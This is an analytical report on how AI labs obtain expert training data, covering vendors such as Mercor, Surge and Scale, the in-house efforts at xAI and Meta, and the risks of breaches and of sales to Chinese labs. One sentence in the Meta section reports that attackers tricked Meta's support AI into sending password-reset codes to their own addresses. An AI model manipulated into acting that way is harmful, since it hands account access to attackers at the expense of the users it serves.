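These cases make experts harder to manage, because detailed instructions, compulsory training and close monitoring help keep standards consistent but are also evidence that the company controls the work. A lab that recruited Californian freelancers directly would have to pass the same test. If courts decide that contractors are employees, keeping people on call will become much more expensive for vendors, and their prices will probably rise.

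### Who can still challenge the best models?

Labs most want tasks that their current model fails, and experts now find far fewer of them. A linguistics expert told The Information in 2025 that he could find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that its successor, GPT-5, couldn't do. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, the cost of each such task would rise from about $1,100 to about $2,700. Dzieza spoke to a linguist whose output of rubrics fell from three or four a week to one at best, and who saw the same happen to everyone else on the project. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months. The two accounts are so similar that they may describe the same project.

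Mathematicians also struggle to write problems that the best models can't solve. Bogdan Grechuk of the University of Leicester, who works for Surge, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT, which answers in half an hour. Models have improved since the linguists' experience with GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra's results in physics suggest that few specialists can now write a well-defined calculation that the best models can't solve.

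Models' abilities are still uneven, however. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may recommend changing between train lines that don't connect. Finding such weaknesses takes imagination and knowledge of everyday work, which a doctorate doesn't guarantee. Demand has shifted toward people with that knowledge. When the linguist looked for another project, he saw requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

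AI models have hardly been tested on many jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five questions in the 29 benchmarks it examined. The count suggests that the shortage is worst in academic subjects, which developers have tested heavily, and that a lab will need people from many more professions. It doesn't show that models would fail in the other 715 occupations, and Mercor sells such tests.

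### Is the vendors' skill rare?

The strongest reason to think labs would struggle to recruit experts themselves is that vendors know who has done good work. Confidentiality agreements forbid contractors to describe their projects in any detail, so a cardiologist can't show a lab the 200 rubrics she wrote for a vendor. The vendor can invite her back the same day, whereas a lab has to start with strangers. If one in four people who pass an interview turns out to be good, a lab has to try out 80 tax lawyers to find 20 good ones. Ten-hour trials at $100 an hour would cost $80,000 and also take up reviewers' time. A frontier lab can afford that, but the trials might take two weeks, and a vendor could have delivered the first batch of work by then.

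The industry's history suggests that newcomers can learn the rest. Mercor had about 30 full-time employees when its revenue reached $50 million a year, according to Contrary Research. Handshake's data business grew from three to 150 people in five months, and by November 2025, in its first year, it was on course for more than $150 million in annual revenue. Micro1 began as a staffing agency for engineers, and Invisible and Pareto began as providers of remote assistants. Edwin Chen of Surge dismisses most of his competitors as "body shops" that supply people without ensuring quality. He is criticising rivals, but he evidently thinks that supplying people is easier than ensuring quality.

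Vendors' networks of experts also overlap. Mercor's contractors sign up with Handshake, Micro1 and others while they wait for work. The screenwriter in Longreads worked on seven projects for four platforms between February and April 2026. All the main labs already buy from several suppliers.

Fast growth shows that it is easy to start selling expert data, but not that the data are good. Handshake also had an advantage that labs lack, because 20 million students and graduates already used its job site and more than a thousand university careers offices paid for access. A lab would have to approach universities, hospitals and professional associations itself, or pay an ordinary recruitment agency to do so.

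But a vendor's records lose value as models improve. A linguist who reliably defeated o3 may be unable to defeat a current model, so vendors and labs must both retest people after each release. Vendors' lasting advantage is that they can staff many professions at short notice. A lab that needs mathematicians and programmers all year could probably learn to recruit and manage them within a few months. Since it knows its own plans, it could also warn people before a pause and pay the best ones a retainer, though it would then be paying them for idle weeks.

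## What happened when labs brought the work in-house?

xAI and Meta have each tried to produce training data on a large scale with their own staff, and both soon had trouble managing the people involved. xAI shrank its team by 40 percent in less than a week, and many of the engineers whom Meta moved into data work were close to revolt. Meta's models have since improved a great deal, but outsiders can't tell how much the engineers' data contributed. OpenAI and several Chinese labs do less of the work themselves. They buy much of the experts' time and keep control of quality.

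### xAI's tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI employs "AI tutors" who rate answers, label material and write examples to train its chatbot, Grok. Most of its rivals rely heavily on contractors from outside firms, but xAI recruited tutors itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). By September 2025 it had about 1,500 tutors, more than all its other employees combined. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the team had grown by about 700 since February. A lab can evidently find data workers quickly without a vendor. Many of the tutors were generalists, who moved between projects such as reviewing videos, audio and long pieces of writing, while specialists stayed with one subject.

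The cuts came with little warning. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that several senior people, including the team's manager, lost access to the company's chat system in early September. xAI then gave tutors less than 24 hours to take tests that would decide their future roles. Some tests covered science, coding and safety. In another, called "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", tutors had to rank posts on the social network X from "Weak" to "Banger". The layoffs began on 12 September, the day the tests were due, so xAI could have had only hours to mark them.

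At least 500 people lost their jobs that evening, most of them generalists. When Reuters asked about the cuts, xAI pointed to a post promising to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Three days later the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told a meeting that the layoffs were over and that the whole team would grow tenfold. Within hours xAI dismissed more than a hundred others, leaving about 900 people. Many of those dismissed appeared to be working abroad through outside agencies.

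xAI was reacting to the same change as the vendors, which were also replacing general raters with experts. But a company with tutors on its payroll can't switch as cheaply as a vendor that uses freelancers. xAI had promised the dismissed US workers pay until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first. If all 500 people in the first group had worked 40 hours a week at $35 an hour, the bottom of the old pay range, and had stayed on the payroll until the end of November, xAI would have spent about $8 million on 11 weeks without work.

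The new specialist jobs paid $45 to $100 an hour. Pasini's plan implied about 9,000 tutors, who would have cost over $800 million a year even at $45 an hour. The team never came near that size. In June 2026 it had hundreds of people, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

xAI did recruit specialists in early 2026, including accountants, scientists and even comedians. One job notice asked for a finance tutor with at least a master's degree and offered up to $100 an hour, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok* reports. In early March, however, xAI dismissed more tutors, and by June it had stopped hiring for these roles. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report, gives one reason: the human-resources department was overloaded and often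 couldn't process new candidates. People who knew of the decision called the pause temporary. It may not even have been complete, since within days xAI was recruiting Chinese tutors, as Liang reported in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026).

The team also kept losing its managers. The head of training in medicine, law and science left in April, and the head of finance training left too. Pasini, who had recently finished secondary school, ran the team until June, when xAI replaced him with an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer in law or medicine, and the two heads of training who left were among the people at xAI most likely to know how.

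Working in-house was only part of the cause. Several of xAI's founders left in early 2026, the company merged with SpaceX in February, and SpaceX was about to list its shares in June. A vendor would also have struggled to serve a customer whose plans changed so often. But the hiring backlog does suggest that xAI lacked an ability vendors have. An ordinary human-resources department isn't set up to screen large numbers of accountants, scientists and comedians, which is the main service vendors sell.

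### Meta drafts its engineers

Meta avoided the recruiting problem by using people it already employed. In March 2026 it set up a unit called Applied AI, led by vice-president Maher Saba, to build a "data engine" for its models. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* describes two teams, one for interfaces and tools and one for tasks, data collection and evaluations, with up to 50 employees per manager. Saba first invited volunteers, but in April he wrote that Meta was moving its strongest engineers to the unit and that "the transfers aren't optional", according to The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*.

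The next month Meta laid off about 8,000 people and reassigned about 7,000 others to AI teams, as LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs* reports. Applied AI ended up with roughly 6,500 people. In *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI*, a forecaster who writes as ddp261 cautions that this number comes from a few news reports that rely largely on anonymous employees, and that Meta hasn't published its own figure. The same analysis says the unit produced coding problems, the tests that check them, and grades for AI-written code.

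If all 6,500 people in Meta's unit had done this work for 40 hours a week, they would have supplied 260,000 hours weekly. Mercor's 30,000 active contractors supply roughly 240,000, at about eight hours each. Some of Meta's people surely had other duties, but even 130,000 hours a week would make the unit one of the larger producers of expert data.

Meta could have bought the work instead, since it already owned 49 percent of Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, had become Meta's chief AI officer. Meta told employees in an internal note that its models still couldn't match people at technical tasks such as writing software, and that it wanted more real-world examples for the models to learn from, according to NewsGhana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*.

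In what appears to be a recording of a meeting on 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why he wanted staff to provide these examples. Hindustan Times, which reported his argument in *'We're in a phase where…'*, could not verify the recording. He said that models now learn by watching very capable people do things, and that Meta's employees are on average much more intelligent than the people a company can hire for such tasks. He argued that if employees built tools and solved problems for the models to learn from, Meta's models would get better at coding faster than its rivals' could. LatestLY notes that he also called this a "hypothesis" in a leaked recording.

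The argument has some merit. Meta's programmers have maintained systems used by billions of people, and they can base tasks on that experience, as Handshake's bankers did with their old deals. Meta also doesn't have to screen its programmers or teach them its software.

But Zuckerberg compared averages, and a lab that buys data can try out a thousand contractors and keep the best 50. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good tests. Capable programmers wrote the tests in SWE-benchVerified, and many of them reject correct solutions. The argument hardly applies outside technology, because Meta presumably employs few experts in fields such as cardiology. Zuckerberg also didn't account for how badly people might work at a job they didn't want.

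### The revolt

Many of the engineers called themselves draftees. Several told WIRED that writing coding problems all day was soul-crushing. In June somebody interrupted a livestreamed meeting, open to thousands of employees, to insult a senior executive. One employee said of the unit, *‘It’s literally the gulag’*, which The Next Web used as the title of its article. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that the reorganisation was "atrocious" and that morale was near the worst he had seen in 20 years.

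On 12 June Zuckerberg admitted in a memo that the changes had caused distress and that Meta had made mistakes. He ruled out further company-wide layoffs in 2026, and Meta moved to limit the number of people per manager. He also described the data work as transitional and promised to find new roles for engineers who were stuck in it, according to ddp261. This was three months after Meta founded the unit, and the company had few other jobs to offer because it had closed many vacancies that spring. ddp261 expected the unit to shrink to about 4,600 people by year-end through resignations, transfers and relabelling of the work.

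Reluctant workers may produce worse data, since a manager can't easily see which checks they have skipped. A freelancer who hates the work can leave, but an employee who has just seen 8,000 colleagues lose their jobs may stay and do the minimum. This is a guess about motives, and some engineers may have written excellent tasks while complaining about the work.

A lab that reassigns its own engineers also loses the work they would otherwise have done. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that Meta had moved between 30 and 50 percent of the engineers on its core product, infrastructure and security teams. On 30 May attackers took over many Instagram accounts, reportedly by tricking Meta's support AI into sending password-reset codes to the attackers' own email addresses. The Next Web reports that this caught the depleted security teams unprepared. The transfers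 may not have caused the attack, but they left fewer people to stop it.

Meta also tried to collect data without asking anyone to write tasks. From April its Model Capability Initiative recorded US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and took occasional screenshots, to gather examples of how people use computers. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. In early June Meta began letting staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month it suspended the collection because the recordings had become visible throughout the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). A lab that avoids vendors to protect its data still has to control who inside the company can see it.

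### Did the engineers' data improve Meta's models?

Meta's models did improve. The company released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports major gains in coding and in the use of tools and computers. Saba said his engineers' corrections had helped improve the model's coding, according to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Saba runs the unit and naturally wants it to look useful, but he is also one of the few people in a position to know whether the corrections helped. Meta was also asking thousands of engineers to use its own coding agent, MetaCode, in their daily work so that its models could learn from how they used it. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought data was Meta's newest advantage and probably its most underappreciated.

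The later models' progress is harder to trace to people. For Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, Meta had the previous model, Muse Spark 1.1, write coding problems and judge whether the new one had solved them. Techlusive's *Meta unveils Muse Code AI coding agent powered by Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta also used more computing power and more varied coding environments. The engineers may have helped build those environments, and their earlier corrections may have made Muse Spark 1.1 a better judge. In September, independent tests of the next version, 1.3, gave mixed results, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026).

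Muse Wonder followed in October. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg called it the company's first frontier model. In Meta's own tests, it beat GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that, among outside testers, Vals ranked it first on cybersecurity tasks and Artificial Analysis found a large improvement over Meta's earlier models.

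This was much faster than ddp261 had expected. In June, ddp261 forecast that Meta would not catch up much and gave an 80 percent chance that its next flagship model would appear between November 2026 and March 2028. Muse Wonder appeared before November 2026.

But Meta had changed more than its data. It planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and had hired prominent researchers a year earlier. In July, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, asked Bosworth why Meta still lacked a leading model despite its computing power and researchers. Bosworth answered that a great model also needs great data. He then blamed the disappointing Llama 4 mainly on research, saying Meta had used up its best new ideas on Llama 3 and fallen behind on reasoning. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that he expected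 to reach superintelligence through scaling, or training ever larger models.

The drafted engineers didn't stop Meta from catching up, and they may have helped a good deal. But Meta might have done just as well if it had bought 260,000 hours a week from vendors and left its engineers in their existing jobs.

### OpenAI buys the people and keeps the platform

When Bloomberg revealed Project Mercury in October 2025, some people concluded that OpenAI was cutting out its vendors. The Deep View's *OpenAI ditches data labelers for Goldman bankers* presented it that way, and in it one software executive argued that hiring experts directly reduces the risks of relying on vendors. Edwin Chen of Surge AI disagreed, saying that hiring experts is relatively easy and the hard part is the technology that turns their work into very good data.

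Both sides were arguing about bringing the work in-house, but OpenAI hadn't fully done that, since outside suppliers still recruited, managed and paid its experts. OpenAI could avoid buying finished tasks from vendors and still rely on them for staffing.

The bankers earned about $150 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Wall Street for AI Training Help*. If the supplier added a markup like Mercor's, OpenAI paid about $225 an hour, more than twice the top rate that xAI offered its finance tutors. In return, OpenAI could end the project without laying anyone off. The chatbot interviews, which took 20 minutes according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI*, also required little work from recruiters.

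OpenAI runs part of the production itself. Material leaked from Mercor in 2026 suggests that OpenAI has its own labelling platform, called Feather, and that Mercor's contractors worked directly in it. OpenAI had also set up two of its models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, to grade the contractors' submissions.

A lab that owns the platform gets much of what it would gain from employing the experts. It can read drafts on the first day, change the instructions immediately and keep its own record of each person's accuracy. If it replaces the supplier, it keeps the tasks and records.

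Another project shows how much work OpenAI still buys from outside firms. For Project Stagecraft, Handshake engaged about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at $50 an hour or more, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation. The freelancers, whose jobs range from farming to commercial flying, follow step-by-step instructions to invent personas from their own occupations and write tasks that reflect real work. The project has involved at least twice as many people as xAI's whole team at its peak, and OpenAI would have little use for most of the freelancers once they had described their jobs.

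### Anthropic and the Chinese labs

Anthropic also buys from Mercor, but it learns about professional work from its customers too. According to 虎嗅网, it sends engineers into client companies to map how they work and install its systems. It started with finance and has since moved on to fields such as law, medicine and science. Financial firms don't readily let outsiders see their business, so Anthropic approached the leading ones individually, and some agreed because they feared a competitor would go first. An engineer who has spent months inside a bank probably has a much better idea of which tasks to order. But she can't write thousands of them herself, and she may not be free to use what she saw, because the records belong to the client.

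The Chinese labs differ widely in how much they buy. People familiar with DeepSeek told 虎嗅网 that nine in ten of its researchers do work related to data and only a few study algorithms. While a research group at one of these labs waits for its turn on the chips, its members can label data. Employing experts is expensive mainly because of their idle time, but using the researchers' idle time this way costs the lab almost nothing extra. This works only for subjects that AI researchers know.

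DeepSeek also has staff whose job is to buy data. One founder, whose app had collected a lot of information on how people use AI, asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend told him to stop making products and sell data instead. Industry insiders say a record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete work process for about 10,000. At 2,000 yuan each, 10,000 records cost 20 million yuan, so a buyer who notices that 5 percent of them are worthless saves the lab 1 million yuan, which is probably enough to cover her salary.

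Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside firms, according to one data vendor. That would make it the clearest case of a lab managing largely on its own. But a vendor can see only that Moonshot rarely buys, not whether it relies on its own staff, model-generated data, or both. Another lab, MiniMax, has only recently begun to set up a purchasing process.

The largest companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, increased their outside purchases in 2026. ByteDance also merged several purchasing and quality-control teams into one top-level department for AI data and safety. A single department can hold every supplier to the same standard and stop a vendor that delivered bad data to one team from selling to another. But the people who choose suppliers and the people who inspect deliveries now have the same boss, who may be reluctant to hear that an expensive purchase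 was a mistake.

Chinese labs also put researchers in charge of deciding what data to get. Tencent gave its AI data department to Yao Shunyu, a researcher who expects data to be the most important area of competition from now on. Another researcher described a team that had mapped its model's abilities as a tree, with more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use. The team adds data for one branch, adjusts the mixture, trains the model and checks which abilities have improved. A vendor would struggle to do this for a lab because it would need access to the model and to everything else in the training mixture.

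### Which parts do labs keep?

The table compares the cases by the three parts of the capacity. Some entries are inferences. For example, no vendor was delivering the work at xAI and Meta, so they must have decided for themselves what to accept.

| Lab | Finding and managing experts | Running production | Deciding what to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Mostly itself, partly through agencies | Itself | Itself |
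| Meta's Applied AI unit | Transferred its own staff | Itself | Itself |
| OpenAI | Suppliers | Suppliers' experts, partly on OpenAI's platform | Itself, with model graders |
| ByteDance | Suppliers, for the data it buys | Mostly suppliers | Its own department |
| Moonshot | Mostly itself | Mostly itself | Itself |

According to 虎嗅网, vendors usually find the people and tasks, and labs do the final quality check. OpenAI and ByteDance fit this description, but xAI, Meta and apparently Moonshot kept nearly all the work in-house. The subject of the data explains these choices better. Meta made its own data for programming, where it already employed thousands of experts, and DeepSeek's researchers can label technical material between experiments. OpenAI used suppliers to find bankers, farmers and pilots. Of these labs, only xAI tried to recruit directly in many professions it didn't know, and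 its hiring process couldn't keep up, as Coase would have expected.

Labs have less control over what a dataset should contain than over whether to accept it. A Mercor vice-president told 虎嗅网 that labs and vendors design some datasets together. A lab can measure that its model is bad at valuing companies, but it may need bankers to explain which valuations matter in practice, and a vendor usually has the bankers. The vendor then helps define the work it will be paid for, so it has some reason to recommend more than the lab needs.

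No lab in the table has clearly let an outside firm make the final decision to accept data. Even if Project Mercury's reviewer worked for a supplier, OpenAI could reject the result. However, a lab that relied on a vendor's word would probably not disclose it.

### The missing comparison

No lab has published a comparison of data made by its own staff with data it bought, so Zuckerberg's hypothesis remains untested in public. Meta could have tested it fairly easily by having its drafted engineers and a vendor's programmers each write 1,000 coding problems to the same specification. A third group would then have checked all the problems without knowing who had written them. If 5 percent of one group's problems and 8 percent of the other's were faulty, the test would have had nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even at five hours per problem, checking would have taken 10,000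 hours, or less than two hours for each person in a unit of 6,500.

Meta could also have trained two copies of a model, one on each half of the data, though the difference between them might have been too small to detect. To judge whether reassigning the engineers was worthwhile, Meta would also have had to count what they cost and the work their old teams left undone without them.

Meta may well have run such a test privately, and it had good reason not to share the result either way. Evidence that the engineers did much better could have helped its rivals, while a finding that they did no better could have discouraged the engineers.

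Most of what outsiders know about xAI's and Meta's efforts comes from layoffs, leaks and angry employees, so the public record probably makes in-house work look worse than it is. A lab with 200 contented specialists producing good data would hardly appear in the news, and Moonshot could be such a lab.

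## What are the risks of relying on a few data vendors?

Since June 2025, Meta has bought almost half of one large data vendor, hackers have breached another, and several have reportedly sold data to Chinese labs. Labs have coped fairly well with losing a supplier because other vendors were ready to take over the work, but switching vendors doesn't undo a leak. One vendor's mistakes could also end up in several companies' models, though this risk is inferred from how the business works, not from a measured example.

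### How concentrated is the market?

The known revenue figures cover different periods:

| Vendor | Gross revenue |
|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 |
| Handshake's AI data business | on course for over $150 million a year in November 2025 |
| AfterQuery | about $100 million a year in 2026 |

The figures for Surge and Scale come from *Feeding the machine*. The table leaves out Turing and dozens of smaller vendors, so it doesn't show market shares. The ranking has clearly changed fast, though. Surge and Scale together took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024. In early 2025, Mercor was earning only about $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By June 2026 its annual rate was $2 billion, and it expects that rate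 to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, as 茄子 reports.

These annual rates are one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so they can make a growing company's revenue look higher than it has been. Mercor's rate for June implies revenue of about $167 million that month, but it averaged $102 million a month over the half-year. Published rates can also be wrong. The Information puts Mercor's half-year revenue of $614 million at 70 percent more than its revenue for all of 2025, which was therefore about $361 million. The Next Web gives a rate of $500 million for September 2025, which fits that total, but Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* gives more than $1 billion. At that higher rate, Mercor would have made $333 million in the last four months of 2025 and less than $30 million in the first eight, although it was already making about $8 million a month in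 March.

Gross revenue also makes a vendor look larger than it is, because it includes money that the vendor passes on to its contractors. Mercor paid its contractors about two thirds of the $614 million, which left roughly $205 million for its own staff, software and profit. If labs paid the experts directly and Mercor only for finding and managing them, Mercor would report about $205 million in revenue for the same work. That smaller figure is a better guide to whether Mercor could survive a bad year, though gross revenue is a better measure of how much expert work would stop if it closed.

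A market with dozens of vendors can still have very few that supply experts in a particular profession. Nearly all of the vendors can provide programmers, but if a lab needs 20 paediatric cardiologists next week, perhaps two can help, and both may well contact the same 20 people.

### Mercor needs the labs too

Makers of foundation models provided $559 million, or about 91 percent, of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. They include the largest labs and newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information. If a customer that provides a fifth of Mercor's revenue left, Mercor would lose about $123 million in revenue over half a year. It would also pay contractors about $82 million less, so the contractors would bear two thirds of the loss and Mercor would have to cover the remaining $41 million.

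This gives large labs considerable bargaining power, but perhaps less than one might infer from the 91 percent figure. Meta stopped working with Mercor in the spring of 2026 and had not resumed by late July, yet Mercor's annual rate still doubled between the start of the year and June. While demand is growing this fast, a vendor can replace even a very large customer, but doing so would be much harder if several labs cut their spending at once.

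Mercor is also trying to depend less on labs. It expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from foundation-model labs by 2028, and expects the labs' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material names the bank Citi and the payments company Ramp as customers. If the forecast is right, labs will have to compete with banks for the same bankers, and they will have less leverage when they threaten to leave Mercor.

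### When a rival buys the supplier

Scale AI had long worked for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft when Meta, which competes with all three, bought 49 percent of it for $14.3 billion. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale because rival labs worried about leaks of their strategy and technology. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that labs wanted to keep Meta from learning which data they demanded most. Scale kept some data contracts and still makes evaluations, but it does less work for the labs than it used to.

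The labs had reason to worry even without proof that Scale would show Meta their files. Their orders alone revealed their models' weaknesses, and Scale's founder was now running Meta's AI work. Scale's promise of confidentiality was also harder to trust because Meta, a rival of the labs, was its largest shareholder.

Meta also had trouble with Scale after buying about half of the company. Reed's *Why is Meta turning to Scale AI rivals Surge and Mercor?* describes doubts among researchers at TBD Lab, Meta's elite research group, about the quality of Scale's data. Meta began to rely more on Scale's competitors Surge and Mercor, and some of the executives who had come from Scale left.

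At Mercor's average price of about $150 an hour, the $14.3 billion Meta spent would have paid for 95 million hours of expert work. Mercor's active contractors work roughly 240,000 hours a week, so they would need more than seven years to supply that much. Meta got more than data from the deal, including Alexandr Wang and several of his colleagues. But as a way to secure expert data, the deal looks very expensive, particularly since it drove away other customers.

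Buteau concludes that neutrality has become part of what vendors sell. Surge has benefited most obviously. It signed OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022 and has since held contracts with almost every frontier lab, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. But Surge's neutrality depends on the wishes of Edwin Chen, who owns about three quarters of the company. A lab can protect itself somewhat with a contract that lets it leave and take its data back if a competitor buys a stake, but the vendor's staff would still remember what they learned.

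### When one breach exposes several labs

In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by a compromise of widely used software. The breach alarmed the labs because, as The Next Web points out, Mercor worked for several of them at once, so a single breach could expose how each one selects data, instructs its labellers and plans its training.

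Nobody outside the investigation knows how much of this the attackers got. A hacking group claimed to have taken more than four terabytes, but Mercor had not confirmed this by early April, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the breach and that outside specialists were investigating. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that the company's spokesperson didn't comment on whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

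Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public comment, while OpenAI kept its projects running as it investigated whether its training data had leaked. Anthropic had said nothing publicly by 4 April, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. OpenAI may have had less at stake, or it may have reasoned that stopping new work wouldn't recover old files. A pause can also do more harm than the leak to a lab in the middle of a training run.

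Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the attackers reportedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the files, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files contain a substantial share of Mercor's projects, which he stresses is unknown, a competitor could get months of expert work for less than Mercor paid for one day of it. Leaked test questions would also be much less useful as tests.

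A vendor's own workers can also be a threat. According to Forbes Hrvatska, five former Mercor employees told Forbes that people suspected of being North Korean operatives had worked for the company under stolen identities. The suspicions went back to November 2024. Some of these workers reportedly worked on projects for American labs such as Anthropic, and one was a trusted project manager. They were among the best at programming tasks and worked up to 80 hours a week. Checks on the data don't reveal who produced it, and a lab that judged these workers only by their code would have rated them highly. Mercor now uses an outside firm to verify identities and says its fraud detection is among the best in the industry.

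In another case, a Mercor manager responsible for the Anthropic account allegedly hired his father and brother as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor found out because it had paid contractors more than it had billed Anthropic. It says it recovered the money and no customer lost any, but two sources told Forbes that Anthropic didn't know about the incident. A lab should probably require its vendors to report such cases, because a manager who passes relatives off as experts to collect bonuses may also be filling a project with people who can't do the work.

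Labs also share other kinds of supplier. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

### Selling to Chinese labs

A vendor can also legally pass on what it has learned from a lab by selling to that lab's competitors. On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* counted at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese labs.

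The $500 million is a rough estimate. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door* attributes it to two data entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at about 2 percent in the second quarter, or at most $40 million a year at its June rate. AfterQuery makes at least $50 million from China, about half its revenue. Together, these sums are less than a fifth of the total, so either Surge, Turing and the smaller vendors sell much more to China or the estimate is too high.

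Mercor at first declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said that they don't disclose their customers. In December, after founders of its competitors Micro1 and Scale had publicly criticised Mercor, its chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese customers. He said they account for under 1 percent of revenue and denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

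Vendors have a strong financial reason to sell the same training environment to as many labs as possible, as soon as possible. ChinaTalk explains that once a vendor has built an environment, another copy costs it almost nothing, and that the environment loses value as models improve. Labs can pay for exclusivity, at up to four or five times the ordinary price, which is about what one would expect if the vendor is giving up three or four other sales.

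An exclusive contract stops a vendor from reselling a product, but not from using what it learned while making it. Suppose a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for an American lab and discovers that its rubric rewards slides with too much text. The vendor can't sell that copy to Tencent, but it can build Tencent another one without the mistake. According to ChinaTalk, Surge's website advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

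Chinese labs also save computing power by buying environments that American labs have already tested. If an American lab tests ten environments and finds that four are useless, a Chinese lab that buys only the other six avoids testing those four. ChinaTalk cites a study in which models' attempts at tasks took up more than 70 percent of the time spent training in such environments. The saving is especially useful to Chinese labs because these attempts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack.

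Notes on a May 2026 post by the researcher Nathan Lambert describe a view among some Chinese labs that the data industry's products were of relatively poor quality and that building environments in-house was often better (bayesiansapien, 2026). Labs with this view could still prefer proven products, since a lab that expects most data to be bad has more reason to buy what OpenAI or Anthropic has kept. However, accounts of individual labs conflict. A vendor told a Chinese news site that Moonshot rarely buys from outside firms, while ChinaTalk cites Forbes and SemiAnalysis as naming Moonshot among Surge's customers.

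American export controls cover advanced chips, but no current rule prevents US companies from selling AI training data to China, according to Roko's Basilisk. Scale dropped a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds, but its competitors kept selling. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy wants targeted restrictions. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force and reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes that label. Representative Michael McCaul wants vendors to choose between such customers and government contracts, according to *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026).

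The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only two or three labs are rich enough to build their own expert networks. He seems to assume that vendors need Chinese revenue to keep serving smaller customers. That is plausible for AfterQuery but hardly for Mercor, which would lose at most 2 percent of its revenue. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, predicts in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* that American pressure would only strengthen China's efforts to become self-reliant.

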